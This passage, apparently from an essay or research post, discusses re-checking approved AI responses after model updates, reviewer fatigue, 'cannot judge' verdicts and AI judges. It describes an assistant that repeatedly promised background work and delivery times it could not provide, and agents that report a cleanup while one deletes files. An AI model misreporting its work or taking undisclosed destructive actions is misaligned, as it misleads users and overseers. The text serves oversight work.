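After a model update, the developer has to recompute every distance and find out which verdicts still apply. Williams and colleagues simulate deployment by having a candidate model answer messages from earlier conversations, and this method suits the task well. The developer can run all the checked inputs through the new model and compare its responses with the approved ones. If 8% of 10,000 responses have changed in meaning, people need to judge those 800 again. The other approvals can stand, provided that the comparison is reliable.

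For agents, the comparison should cover actions as well as words. Two versions may both report that they cleaned up a folder, even though one archived the files and the other deleted them.

The inputs also go out of date as people find new uses for AI. This may partly explain why forecasts of misbehaviour were less accurate when OpenAI based them on the older WildChat conversations. A checked set probably goes out of date too, so each entry should have a date, and reviewers should keep adding conversations from current traffic even when the detector flags very few.

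### Tired reviewers and cases nobody can judge

If one flag in 223 is a real failure, a reviewer who reads 50 flags a day would see a failure about every four and a half working days. After hundreds of harmless cases, a reviewer can easily start approving everything. If tired reviewers miss 30% of the failures they read, they catch about 31 of the 45 that reach them, and the other 14 enter the checked set as approved cases.

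Mixing known failures into the queue makes failures less rare, as well as helping to measure reliability. Two or three a day for each reviewer would be enough to help. Developers can watch for other signs of fatigue, such as reviews that take less and less time. If these signs appear, raising the threshold may be better than asking for faster work, because a careless approval does more harm to the checked set than an unread case.

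Reviewers also need a "cannot judge" verdict, in addition to approval and rejection. Without it, they will probably approve many responses that merely look reasonable. Like other doubtful entries, cases marked "cannot judge" should not count as coverage until a specialist or a practical test has settled them.

Sometimes the evidence needed to judge a case only appears later. Sheahan describes an assistant that kept promising to work in the background and gave estimated delivery times. The user waited several hours before the assistant said it could not do the work. A reviewer who saw only the first promise might not have known whether the assistant could work in the background, but the later messages showed that it could not. Keeping difficult cases open for a few days would let reviewers see how they turn out.

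More capable AI judges may also help. When Sheahan asked models to rate the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 7, GPT-5's ratings were closer to those of human experts than the ratings of two older models, o3 and o1. But agreement with experts cannot show that a model is right about cases the experts cannot judge. If neither people nor tests can settle whether a kind of response is acceptable, the developer can restrict what the model may do in such cases, for example by letting it propose a change to a database but not make one.
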